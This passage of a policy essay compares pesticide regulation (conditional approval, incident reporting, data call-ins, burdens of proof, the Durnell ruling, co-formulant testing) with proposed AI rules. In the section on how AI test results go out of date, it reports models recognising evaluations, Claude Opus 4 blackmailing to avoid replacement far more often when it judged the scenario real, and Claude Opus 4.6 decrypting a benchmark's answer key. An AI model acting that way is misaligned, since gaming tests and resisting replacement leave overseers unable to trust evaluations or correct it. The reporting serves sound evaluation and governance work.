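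GAO had first raised the problem in 1986, according to *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013), a news report on Phys.org. EPA replied that its own 2012 review had found no effect on the safety of approved products. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had campaigned on the issue, saw the audit as confirmation of its own findings. NRDC's *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess* points to two pesticides in the audit, foramsulfuron and acetamiprid, where EPA had followed up poorly.

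EPA then went through its files and reported that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data and that it had finished reviewing the data. This is consistent with GAO's findings, since poor records can hide compliance as easily as noncompliance. But EPA had to conduct a special search for information that a working record system would have provided routinely.

EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014) describes GAO's recommendation that the agency build an automated tracking system and, until it was ready, give staff a uniform method for recording what companies had sent. EPA updated its guidance in 2013. The automated system took much longer, and GAO closed that recommendation only after EPA sent it further documents in June 2024. EPA can now produce live reports on conditional registrations. It also grants far fewer of these registrations and no longer uses them for new active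 ingredients. These limits may have reduced the risk more than the software did.

AI regulators would probably find conditional approval attractive, because some risks appear only when millions of people use a model. The American record suggests setting few conditions and recording a due date for each from the first day. The approval could also lapse automatically if the evidence didn't arrive.

### Incident reports for AI

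AI law already requires incident reporting, with shorter deadlines than pesticide law. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report once they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, on which this duty depends.

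For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the same limits of two, ten and 15 days, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

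California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control over a model. It also includes one kind of near miss, in which a model gets around controls by deceiving its developer and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

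A pesticide maker that hears of one alleged poisoning must report it, but a case in which a chatbot encouraged one user to harm himself would probably fall outside SB 53. Many pesticide reports are weak evidence individually, but together they can help a regulator notice a pattern that no single case proves. AI developers could submit quarterly counts of less serious complaints, by model and type of harm, with usage figures so that officials could calculate rates. This would cost little and avoid sending millions of private conversations to a government office.

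Public access is also weaker. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. It must also give members of the public a way to report incidents, which is a useful check on developers. Independent databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news coverage, so they miss incidents that journalists don't hear about.

The 30-day rule for studies is the part of section 6(a)(2) most worth copying. A developer's own testers may find that a released model gives much better help with a cyberattack than the original tests showed. If nobody has been hurt, there is no incident to report. The closest existing duty is the Code's requirement to update a model's report when its safety argument no longer holds, but the developer decides whether the new result is that serious. Under a rule like EPA's, the developer would have to hand over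 any result showing a new dangerous ability, or a known one at a higher success rate, even if it thought the result was insignificant.

### How AI test results go out of date

A well-run toxicity study stays informative for decades, even if researchers later look for effects it missed. A test of an AI model loses value much faster, because its result depends on how hard the testers tried and what tools they gave the model, and later users may try harder with better tools.

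In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl, Xu and colleagues (2025) used only eight hours on one high-end AI chip to improve an open-weight model's performance on a set of hacking exercises. Their methods included refining the prompts, reorganising the steps of the task and allowing more attempts. One method involved further training, but the others left the model's weights unchanged. The success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point.

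Sometimes a model performs better simply because it is allowed to work for longer. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models through simulated attacks on computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Using the larger budget took no special skill. A test that stops at 10 million tokens therefore measures only what a model can do within that budget, and larger budgets tend to become more affordable as the price of running a given model falls.

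A result can also be wrong from the start because the model recognised the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

Models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues put models in a fictional company where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This is a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its choices. Still, a gap that large makes it hard to take a clean test result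 at face value.

Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of 1,266 hard web-search questions. On two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, and found and decrypted the answer key. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had looked at early versions of the same model. They mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

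### Ordering new tests for a model in use

An AI version of the data call-in looks workable for models that a developer runs on its own servers. The regulator knows whom to notify, the developer has the model, and many tests take only days. The EU already has part of this power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. The Act does not seem to let regulators make the developer run and pay for a specified new test, with automatic suspension if it doesn't.

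Deadlines for AI models would have to be much shorter. Dacthal's thyroid study was late by three times as long as GPT-4 was available in ChatGPT. For most capability tests, it might be reasonable to give developers ten days to respond and two months to deliver the results, and to send the notice of suspension the day after a missed deadline. Unlike in the Dacthal case, the regulator should also be able to keep a suspension in place if the new results are bad.

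Writing the order would be harder than enforcing it. EPA can cite published guidelines for most of its toxicity studies, whereas an AI regulator would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the steps to stop the model from recognising the test. A vague order would let a developer comply with half-hearted testing. Officials could reduce that risk by repeating a sample of the tests themselves.

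For an open-weight model, the original developer is the obvious recipient of an order for evidence, at least while it still distributes the model. It knows the model best, and the threat of having to stop distribution gives it some reason to comply. If it has stopped distributing the model or closed down, the regulator could turn to the cloud companies that offer the model to customers and to businesses that sell products built on it. They earn money from the model and can stop offering it. The regulator can't in practice compel someone running a private copy. But anyone can test an open-weight model, including a government institute, so the regulator can get the evidence even if nobody obeys the order, though it can't do as much with the results.

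Under pesticide law, a company that buys a registered pesticide to mix into its own product doesn't have to supply data on the purchased ingredient or pay for the use of existing data. The supplier bears the cost of the data and can recover it in the price. The same arrangement would suit businesses that rent a base model from its developer. The developer would pay for tests of the base model and spread the cost over its customers, while each customer would test only what it had added.

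Open weights are usually free, so the cost of a required study can't be recovered through the price. The rules for joint studies would work better for these models. Every company above a certain revenue that hosted or sold the model would receive the order. The companies would have a short period to agree on how to split the cost, perhaps in proportion to use, before an arbitrator decided for them. A company that started selling the model later would have to compensate those that had paid, but this rule would apply for a year or two instead of the 15 years used for pesticides. Without the compensation rule, each company would do best to wait for the others to pay.

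Small users need separate treatment. When EPA sets data requirements for minor uses of a pesticide, it must consider whether the cost would discourage companies from producing the data. A hobbyist or a small clinic with a modified model could not pay for a serious set of safety tests, so re-certification would have to rely mostly on shared results for the base model. Those results are weaker evidence once someone has trained the model further.

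## Who must prove what, and what approval protects a company from

A data call-in forces a company to supply studies, but it doesn't settle who has to convince the regulator once the studies arrive, or who has to reopen the approval if the results look bad. Lawyers call the duty to supply evidence the burden of production, and the duty to convince the decision-maker the burden of persuasion. The side with the burden of persuasion loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Neither burden has any effect until someone starts a proceeding.

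### Who carries each burden

A company seeking its first approval carries all three burdens and cannot sell the product if it fails to meet them. After approval, the burdens may fall on different parties, and the US and the EU divide them differently.

| Stage | Who starts it | Who supplies the evidence | Who must persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval, US and EU | The company | The company | The company |
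| US 15-year review | EPA | The company, when EPA orders studies | The company, in law |
| US cancellation | EPA | EPA first, then the company | Whoever defends the registration |
| EU renewal | The company | The company | The company |
| EU withdrawal before expiry | The Commission | The Commission, which can ask the company for more | The Commission |

The Federal Register's *Pesticides procedural regulations for registration review* (2006) puts the burden of showing that a product qualifies on those who want it registered or kept registered. They bear that burden "at all times", even when EPA is trying to cancel a registration. Under the eCFR's *Rules of Practice Governing Hearings*, EPA must give its reasons and their factual basis, and if the company demands a hearing, EPA presents its case first. But the side defending the registration bears the "ultimate burden of persuasion" on every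 issue, so a judge who can't tell whether a pesticide's benefits justify its risks should rule against the company.

In the EU, the burden of persuasion is on the company when an approval comes up for renewal and on the Commission at other times. To withdraw an approval early under Article 21 of the pesticide Regulation, the Commission must conclude that the substance no longer meets the criteria. In 2018 the General Court held, in a case about neonicotinoid insecticides, that the Commission has to prove this. The Commission's proposal to drop most expiry dates would save toxicologists' time. Unless the final law provides otherwise, it would probably also move the burden of persuasion from companies to the Commission for most substances.

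### How American companies came to carry the burden

The American rule used to be the reverse. Until 1964, a company could answer a government challenge with a "protest registration", which kept its product on the market while the government tried to prove it ineffective or unsafe. Congress abolished these registrations, but officials still rarely acted. *FIFRA and the RPAR Process*, a 1980 chapter from National Academies Press, reports that in 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked the Department of Agriculture, which then licensed pesticides, to cancel every registration of the insecticide DDT. The department refused and the group sued. In 1971 the court held that once somebody raises a substantial question about a pesticide's safety, the manufacturer has to justify keeping it registered.

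Velsicol, the sole manufacturer of the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane, challenged this rule after EPA suspended many of their uses. Unusually, the Secretary of Agriculture, Earl Butz, took the company's side against EPA. Velsicol argued that EPA should carry the ultimate burden of proof, at least when it wanted to stop sales before a full cancellation hearing. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in its 1976 opinion (on Justia). It held that EPA had to present enough evidence to require a response, but that the burden of persuasion then stayed with the company.

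EPA had shown that the chemicals caused cancer in laboratory animals and that their breakdown products were in the body fat of more than 90% of Americans. It had not shown that the chemicals had caused cancer in any person. The judges accepted this evidence because they required substantial, but not conclusive, evidence of a serious risk.

Some members of Congress thought EPA and the courts had gone too far. In 1975 Congress required EPA to consult the Department of Agriculture and a new panel of scientists before cancelling a pesticide. According to the National Academies Press chapter, the panel was partly a check on the argument that ignorance about a chemical's effects is reason enough to ban it. Placing the burden of persuasion on companies means accepting that argument if the burden is taken to its limit. The argument will come up again for AI, where such ignorance is more common.

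### The rebuttable presumption against registration

By the mid-1970s EPA had won several cancellation cases, but about 35,000 products needed a review under the 1972 safety standard. In *Regulating Pesticides*, a 1993 report for a federal body that advises on agency procedure, the law professor Donald Hornstein explains that EPA's lawyers had simplified their cases by concentrating on a few issues instead of arguing about everything a pesticide did. These issues were cancer in animals, widespread human exposure, and growing resistance among pests, which weakened the case for the pesticide's benefits. EPA's scientists used the same idea for the larger review. In late 1975 the agency adopted the "rebuttable presumption against registration", under which it presumed from certain kinds of evidence of risk that a pesticide should lose its registration unless somebody showed otherwise.

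EPA had to issue a presumption if a pesticide met any of its risk criteria. Some criteria covered immediate poisoning of people, domestic animals or wildlife, measured against fixed lethal doses. Others covered long-term harm, including tumours in people or test animals, genetic mutations confirmed by several tests, and expected deaths among endangered species. A pesticide also met the criteria if a single poisonous exposure had no antidote or emergency treatment. Officials did not consider benefits at this stage, so an industry could not prevent a review by pointing to the value of the crop.

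The manufacturer then had 45 days to reply, or up to 105 with good cause. It could show that EPA had misapplied the criteria, that some restriction would make significant harm unlikely, or that the benefits exceeded the risks. EPA planned to publish its analysis of the replies, weigh risks against benefits, consult the Department of Agriculture and the scientific panel, and decide within about 300 days of the first notice.

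EPA never met this schedule. By mid-1979 it had started the process fewer than thirty times and finished it seven times. Each case required a review of every use of the chemical, and EPA had few people to do it. Missing a deadline also had no consequences, since a pesticide under a presumption stayed on sale.

Manufacturers complained that the presumption resembled a criminal indictment issued before anyone had weighed the evidence. In 1978 Congress limited such reviews to cases with a "validated test or other significant evidence" of unreasonable risk, and the process became known as special review. EPA replaced the old triggers in 1985. The current rules, which appear in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Subpart A General Provisions*, still put the burden of persuasion on those defending the product. But EPA now "may" open a special review when it has the evidence, whereas the old criteria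 required it to issue a presumption. EPA also began warning manufacturers privately and hearing their replies before announcing anything.

This made the process fairer to companies without making it faster. The reviews of captan, the cadmium fungicides and a group called the EBDCs took nine, ten and more than twelve years. EPA started no special reviews between 1988 and Hornstein's 1993 report, and relied on private negotiations instead. In 1988, for example, it told the makers of the weedkiller atrazine that it was considering a special review. One company disputed EPA's estimate of the risks but offered to restrict the product to certified workers, limit its use on some crops and require protective clothing. EPA later dropped the idea after accepting a different reading of a study on dogs. Workers got some protection sooner than they would have through a formal review, but outsiders had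 little chance to question the agreement.

### Why the approved product keeps its advantage

Hornstein's main criticism is that delay makes the burden of persuasion ineffective, because a company that fails to prove its case loses nothing until there is a decision. A 1977 Senate study found that cancellation hearings had averaged more than 1,000 days. Hearings also occupied so many EPA staff that the agency had reason to accept a weaker restriction to avoid one, and companies knew this.

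The company also produces most of the evidence, and it has no commercial reason to look hard for problems with its own product. In the 1970s an internal EPA audit of 23 randomly chosen pesticides found that all but one of the tests it examined were too unreliable to demonstrate safety. Around the same time, investigators discovered that Industrial Biotest, the country's largest chemical testing firm, had falsified data on more than 200 pesticides.

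There is a good reason for some of the inertia, because farmers may turn to a worse pesticide if EPA removes one for poor data. Critics of EPA's action against ethylene dibromide, a soil fumigant, argued that it spared consumers a small risk in their food but exposed farmworkers to a larger one from the substitutes. This problem rarely arises at first approval, because nobody depends on the product yet.

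Hornstein proposed that Congress set a date from which any high-priority pesticide with significant data gaps would be off the market until the company filled them, provided the gaps were within its control. EPA would not have to prove danger or win a hearing first. This seems right as far as it goes, because a burden of persuasion has little force unless failing to meet it has consequences.

### Monsanto v. Durnell

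Approval also gives a company some protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court greatly expanded that protection in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, a 7–2 decision on 25 June 2026.

John Durnell used Monsanto's Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. In 2019 he sued in a Missouri state court, arguing among other things that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label. The jury awarded him $1.25 million on that claim, and a state appeals court upheld the verdict. Monsanto argued that FIFRA forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

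Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto. Both sides accepted that a duty under state injury law counts as a state requirement. EPA approves a label only after finding that it contains every warning needed to protect health, and the company must then use that label until EPA approves or orders a change. Federal law therefore required Monsanto to sell Roundup without a cancer warning, while the Missouri verdict required it to add one. The majority relied heavily on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Court read a nearly identical clause as blocking suits over FDA-approved medical devices.

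Durnell objected that evidence of harm can emerge long after EPA approves a label. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026) reports that Justice Jackson pointed out at the April hearing how much science can change in the 15 years between reviews. The majority answered that FIFRA already provides for new evidence. Companies must report it or face penalties, EPA can order studies, and anyone can petition EPA to change or cancel a registration and go to court if EPA refuses. EPA had also commissioned new assessments of glyphosate after the 2015 cancer classification. The majority also thought it unfair to punish a company for using the label the government had told it to use.

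The majority's list of EPA's tools is a good answer to the complaint that the agency lacks the power to respond, but it doesn't show that EPA responds in time, because the majority didn't examine how long the agency takes to use them. EPA's interim decision on glyphosate had already failed in court, which left the 1993 reregistration as its latest full review decision still in force.

Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. Under FIFRA, registration is no defence to an offence under the Act and is only "prima facie evidence" that a product complies, which means it can be rebutted. One offence is selling a "misbranded" pesticide, such as one whose label lacks a necessary warning. In Jackson's view, Missouri was enforcing the same duty that FIFRA imposes, and EPA's approval of the label could not settle whether Monsanto had met it.

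Jackson pointed out that in 2000 EPA had fined Monsanto for misbranding over a label the agency had approved in 1999. The label, for another Roundup product, didn't warn of leaks, and EPA had since decided that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions. Yet the government had assured the Court that EPA doesn't bring such cases against companies using an approved label. Jackson also cited at least six occasions on which EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval. The majority replied that the provision on registration as a defence applies only to EPA's own enforcement, and that cancer warnings do need the agency's approval.

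### What the Court had decided in 2005

Both sides claimed support from *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which farmers sued Dow because its pesticide had stunted their crops in certain soil and the label had not warned them. The Court held that states could enforce labelling duties equivalent to FIFRA's own, and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the state duties in this case were equivalent.

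The *Durnell* majority distinguished *Bates* on the ground that it concerned how well a pesticide worked, which EPA had not reviewed, whereas EPA does review safety. Jackson answered that the 2005 decision did not depend on this difference. Soon after *Bates*, the Court also told a lower court to reconsider a case about safety warnings in light of that decision, which would have been pointless if approval blocked all such claims. Her reading of *Bates* seems stronger. But the majority's distinction suggests a sensible limit for other fields: approval should protect a company only on questions the regulator has examined.

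### When approval replaces lawsuits

The ruling affects many people. Michael Herz, a law professor, writes in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* that Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, with some 65,000 state suits still pending. Herz stresses that the decision still allows other kinds of claims and depends on the wording of one statute. States can also still ban a pesticide outright, since the clause covers only labels and packaging. Even so, plaintiffs had won most often by arguing that Monsanto failed to warn them, and they can no longer make that argument.

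There is a serious case for the result. Aidala, Burchi and Hansen (2026) write for a law firm that advises pesticide companies. Their paper, *Roundup®, FIFRA, and Federal Uniformity*, welcomes the clarity of having labels settled by EPA rather than by juries in fifty states. At the hearing, Monsanto's lawyer put it more sharply, saying "every jury is a new day." A jury sees one sick person and has no duty to consider farmers or the other studies. About a dozen juries have found that Roundup caused cancer, while regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the EU have concluded that glyphosate is not carcinogenic.

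However, lawsuits can act as a "catalyst" that makes manufacturers look for injuries and update their labels, as Jackson noted, quoting *Bates*. EPA's process does this badly. Lawsuits don't have to wait for a place in the agency's schedule, and the people who bring them have a strong personal reason to do so. Once approval blocks these lawsuits, a company that learns of a new risk must still report it, but it has less to lose if EPA takes ten years to respond. The more an approval protects a company in court, the more the public depends on the regulator to review that approval promptly.

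### Who would carry the burdens for AI

Safety cases place the heaviest burden of proof on developers. A developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice produce a dangerous virus, and support this with trials in which novices used it and failed. If the model could help, the developer would have to argue that its filters and monitoring stop it from doing so, and show how they held up when skilled people attacked them. Under the licensing scheme in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the developer would have to start the process, supply the evidence and persuade the regulator.

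The reasoning behind the 1971 DDT ruling supports this arrangement. The developer knows the model best, earns money from it and can choose not to release it, so it should bear the burden of uncertainty. But nobody yet knows how to prove some of the most important claims, such as that a very capable model will not deceive the people supervising it. A strict regulator might therefore never approve anything, while a lenient one might accept a well-written argument with little evidence. Limiting each safety case to named risks and conditions of use would help with both problems.

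At the other extreme, a draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would put the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic circulated the bill in the US Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order and make the case itself.

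The draft does require developers to let outside evaluators assess their models, so it puts some of the burden of production on them. The government would carry the other two burdens. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

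Pesticide law also has an imminent-hazard test, but EPA applies it itself, and only to stop sales before deciding on cancellation. Anthropic's draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it met a similar test. The evidence on heptachlor and chlordane would probably have failed the draft's test, because those chemicals threatened people with cancer over decades.

One argument for the draft is that officials may abuse a power to switch off a company's main product. Hashim, a critic of the bill, says "a capricious executive branch" has targeted Anthropic. Millions of people may also rely on a model, and a judge is better placed than an agency head to resist political pressure. These are good reasons to involve a court, but they don't mean the government must win its case before it can act. A law could let the agency suspend a model briefly and give the developer a hearing within days. TechSpot's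 *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson defending the draft's contents as "sensible policies".

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican and Democratic members introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require documentation for each model, risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. These are mostly burdens of production. The bill also sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding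 audits.

The FRONTIER Act's approach is attractive because auditors can test a developer's evidence without the government first hiring hundreds of specialists. Hashim also thinks it would make a dangerous model easier to block than Anthropic's draft would. But even with good audits, a developer keeps the advantage that pesticide companies have if its model stays in service until an official acts on an auditor's doubts.

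Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined stronger legislation the following month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would apply without the government having to start or prove anything, so developers, who usually benefit from delay, would briefly be held back by it. The strength of the power to block training would depend on who has to persuade whom. It would be far stronger if an agency could use it on reasonable evidence than if the agency had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

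A version of the rebuttable presumption could work between these extremes for models already in use. If a repeatable test showed that a model could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, the presumption would be against keeping it in unrestricted service. The developer could rebut this by showing that the test was flawed, that its safeguards prevent the harm, or that the benefits outweigh the harm, for instance because defenders gain more than attackers. To avoid EPA's experience, the list of triggers would have to be short, and missing the deadline would have to carry a penalty. A developer that did not respond within a few weeks could lose permission to offer the dangerous ability to the public while keeping the rest of the model in service.

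### Overriding state law

Both federal bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and both would leave child-safety laws alone. A draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's draft would go further than the FRONTIER Act by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

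The case for a single federal rule is stronger for AI than for pesticides, because soil, crops and pests differ between Missouri and California, while a developer generally offers the same model in both. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but it also argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on any. That second point is the best argument for leaving the states some power. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only a new Act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

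The AI bills would also give developers more protection than FIFRA gives pesticide makers, for comparatively little scrutiny. FIFRA blocks state labeling rules because EPA has reviewed and approved each label, but states can still ban the product. Anthropic's draft would take away states' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk, even though no federal official had approved that model. This is hard to justify under the reasoning in *Durnell*, where protection followed from EPA's safety review.

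Congress would also need to state whether an AI law blocks claims for damages. The Court treats duties under state injury law as "requirements", so a clause that seems to cover only state regulation can also end private lawsuits. If re-certification gave developers some protection from lawsuits, the law could limit it to risks the regulator had tested and deny it to developers that withheld evidence. The protection could also end on the date the next review is due. If the review were late, the model would stay in service but its developer would be exposed to claims, and so would have a reason to want the review finished on time.

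## Approving the ingredient and approving the product

The Roundup that John Durnell sprayed contains glyphosate, water, and surfactants, which are soap-like chemicals that help the spray stick to leaves and soak in. Yet most of the long-term animal studies behind regulators' conclusions on glyphosate tested it alone. Pesticide law is meant to cover the difference by having regulators examine both the active ingredient and the finished product, but the two examinations together can still miss some harms.

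### What regulators examine at each level

The EU approves active substances centrally and leaves products to its member states, but the two levels overlap. A company seeking approval for an active substance must also submit at least one product containing it, known as the representative product. National authorities later examine each product's full recipe, doses and crops under local conditions. The EU groups its members into three zones so that one country can assess a product and others in the zone can rely on the result.

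In the US, EPA registers each pesticide product separately but reviews products by active ingredient, so one review can change the labels of all the products that contain that ingredient. This saves a lot of work because there are many thousands of products.

Both systems focus most of the expensive testing on the active ingredient, including the long-term animal studies of cancer and reproduction. Tests of the finished product are mainly short and show what happens when an animal swallows or inhales it once, or gets it on its skin or in its eyes. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, a 2021 commentary critical of current regulation, says nearly all US risk assessments are based on studies of the almost pure active ingredient.

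The other ingredients get less attention. EU law calls them co-formulants, and US law calls them inert ingredients, although "inert" means only that they are not there to kill the pest. EFSA (2022) reviewed the files on 58 active substances and found 182 co-formulants in 82 representative products. The toxicity data on these co-formulants came mainly from safety data sheets, short hazard summaries that chemical suppliers give their customers.

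This division exists for practical reasons. A two-year rat study for every product would be expensive, use many animals and lose some of its value whenever the recipe changed.

### The confidential formula

A US applicant files a confidential statement of formula, which lists every ingredient and how much of it the product contains. Each amount has an upper and a lower limit. In the wording given in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the company certifies that no ingredient will fall outside these limits and that, where EPA requires a named supplier, it will buy only from that supplier. Unless the company proposes different limits, EPA applies standard ones:

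| Ingredient's stated share of the product | Permitted variation, relative to the stated amount |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 10% either way |
| Over 1% and up to 20% | 5% either way |
| Over 20% | 3% either way |

A weedkiller that lists its active ingredient at 40% may contain between 38.8% and 41.2%. Because the approval is tied to a formula that a chemist can measure, EPA can take a bottle from a shop, analyse it and act against the company if the contents don't match.

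Outsiders usually can't see a pesticide's full formula, but the EU's General Court made an exception in June 2025 for the fungicide Captan 80 WG. According to the case note *Case T-222/23, Arysta Lifescience v. European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, the court upheld EFSA's decision to release the full list of co-formulants because farmers put them into the environment whenever they use the product. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to a substance that isn't on the market yet.

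### The quicker route for a copy

A company that wants to sell a copy of a registered US product can cite the original studies instead of repeating them, paying their owner where the law requires compensation. It must show that its product is identical or substantially similar to the original in composition and labelling, or that any differences would not significantly increase the risk. EPA must by law speed up these applications, with a default limit of 90 days from a complete application. In the EU, a company can rely on another's studies with the owner's permission or once the studies' legal protection has expired. It must still disclose its product's full composition and show that its active substance is equivalent to the approved one.

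Equivalence can be hard to establish even for a single chemical, because two factories can make the same molecule with different impurities. When the insecticide cypermethrin came up for renewal, EFSA reported that it lacked data on the composition of the batches used in the wildlife studies, so nobody could be sure that the tested material matched what was on sale. The Commission renewed the approval anyway, and in December 2025 the EU's highest court found that the lower court had not given adequate reasons for accepting this.

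### When the product is more toxic than its ingredient

In *Major Pesticides Are More Toxic to Human Cells*, Mesnage, Defarge and colleagues (2014) exposed three human cell lines to nine pesticides, testing each as a pure active ingredient and as a commercial product. They measured the cells' energy production, membrane damage and signs of programmed cell death. Eight of the nine products were more toxic than their active ingredients, by up to a thousand times. The fungicides were the most toxic, with effects starting at concentrations 300 to 600 times lower than those farmers spray.

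A 2016 study by an overlapping group, *Co-Formulants in Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Disrupt Aromatase Activity in Human Cells*, tried to identify the ingredient responsible. The researchers compared three glyphosate weedkillers with glyphosate alone and the main co-formulant alone, each at the level present in the product. Two of the products killed half the cells at 86 and 89 parts per million, roughly a hundredth of the lowest dose used in farming. The co-formulant alone was about as toxic as the whole product, while glyphosate alone did not stop the cells' energy production or break their membranes.

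Cells in a dish have no skin, gut or liver to protect them, and surfactants break up cell membranes much as washing-up liquid breaks up grease. A thousandfold difference in a dish could therefore be far smaller in a person. Critics were also wary because Gilles-Éric Séralini, who co-wrote both papers, had led a study linking Roundup and genetically modified maize to tumours in rats, which its journal retracted in 2013 as inconclusive.

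Tests on whole animals give more mixed results. *Unidentified Inert Ingredients in Pesticides*, a 2006 review, reports that some glyphosate products are 10 to 100 times more toxic to fish than glyphosate alone. *Biochemical and Behavioral Responses in the Killer Shrimp Dikerogammarus villosus*, a 2025 paper, describes an experiment in which Takács and colleagues tested three insecticides on water fleas. One product was 46.5 times more toxic than its active ingredient, but the other two were less toxic than theirs. Testing only the active ingredient can therefore underestimate or overestimate a product's toxicity.

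Testing a product bought off the shelf, however, may not show which ingredient caused an effect. In *Assessment of Cytotoxic and Genotoxic Responses to an Ipfencarbazone-Based Herbicide* (2026), the researchers could not tell which effects came from the active ingredient, because the manufacturer had not disclosed the other ingredients.

In its 2024 review of the weedkiller fenoxaprop-P-ethyl, *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance fenoxaprop‐P‐ethyl*, EFSA noted that both representative products were more toxic to wildlife in short-term tests than the active substance. Each product also contained a co-formulant for which there was too little data on repeated exposure. There is good evidence that a product's recipe changes its short-term toxicity, but it is much less certain whether recipes cause long-term disease in people, partly because so few long-term tests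 of whole products exist.

### The Blaise ruling

In the leading European case on this question, French prosecutors charged a group of activists, the "Voluntary Reapers of GMOs", with damaging cans of Roundup and other glyphosate weedkillers in shops in three towns in the south-west, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *There are no grounds to question the validity of the regulation* (2019). The activists' defence depended on EU pesticide law being invalid, so the French court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the law was cautious enough. The French court was concerned, among other things, that companies had to provide only "cursory tests" of the finished product.

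On 1 October 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) upheld Regulation 1107/2009, but only by reading it strictly. It held that authorities must consider the combined effects of a product's ingredients both when they approve the active substance and when they authorise the product. Although the Regulation doesn't list the long-term tests a product must undergo, the court ruled that authorities must have enough evidence to exclude the risk that the product itself causes cancer or other long-term harm, and that cursory tests would not be enough. The company has the burden of proof, because nobody may presume that a pesticide is harmless.

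The activists' argument failed, but campaigners gained a ruling they could use against almost any approval.

### What regulators did about it

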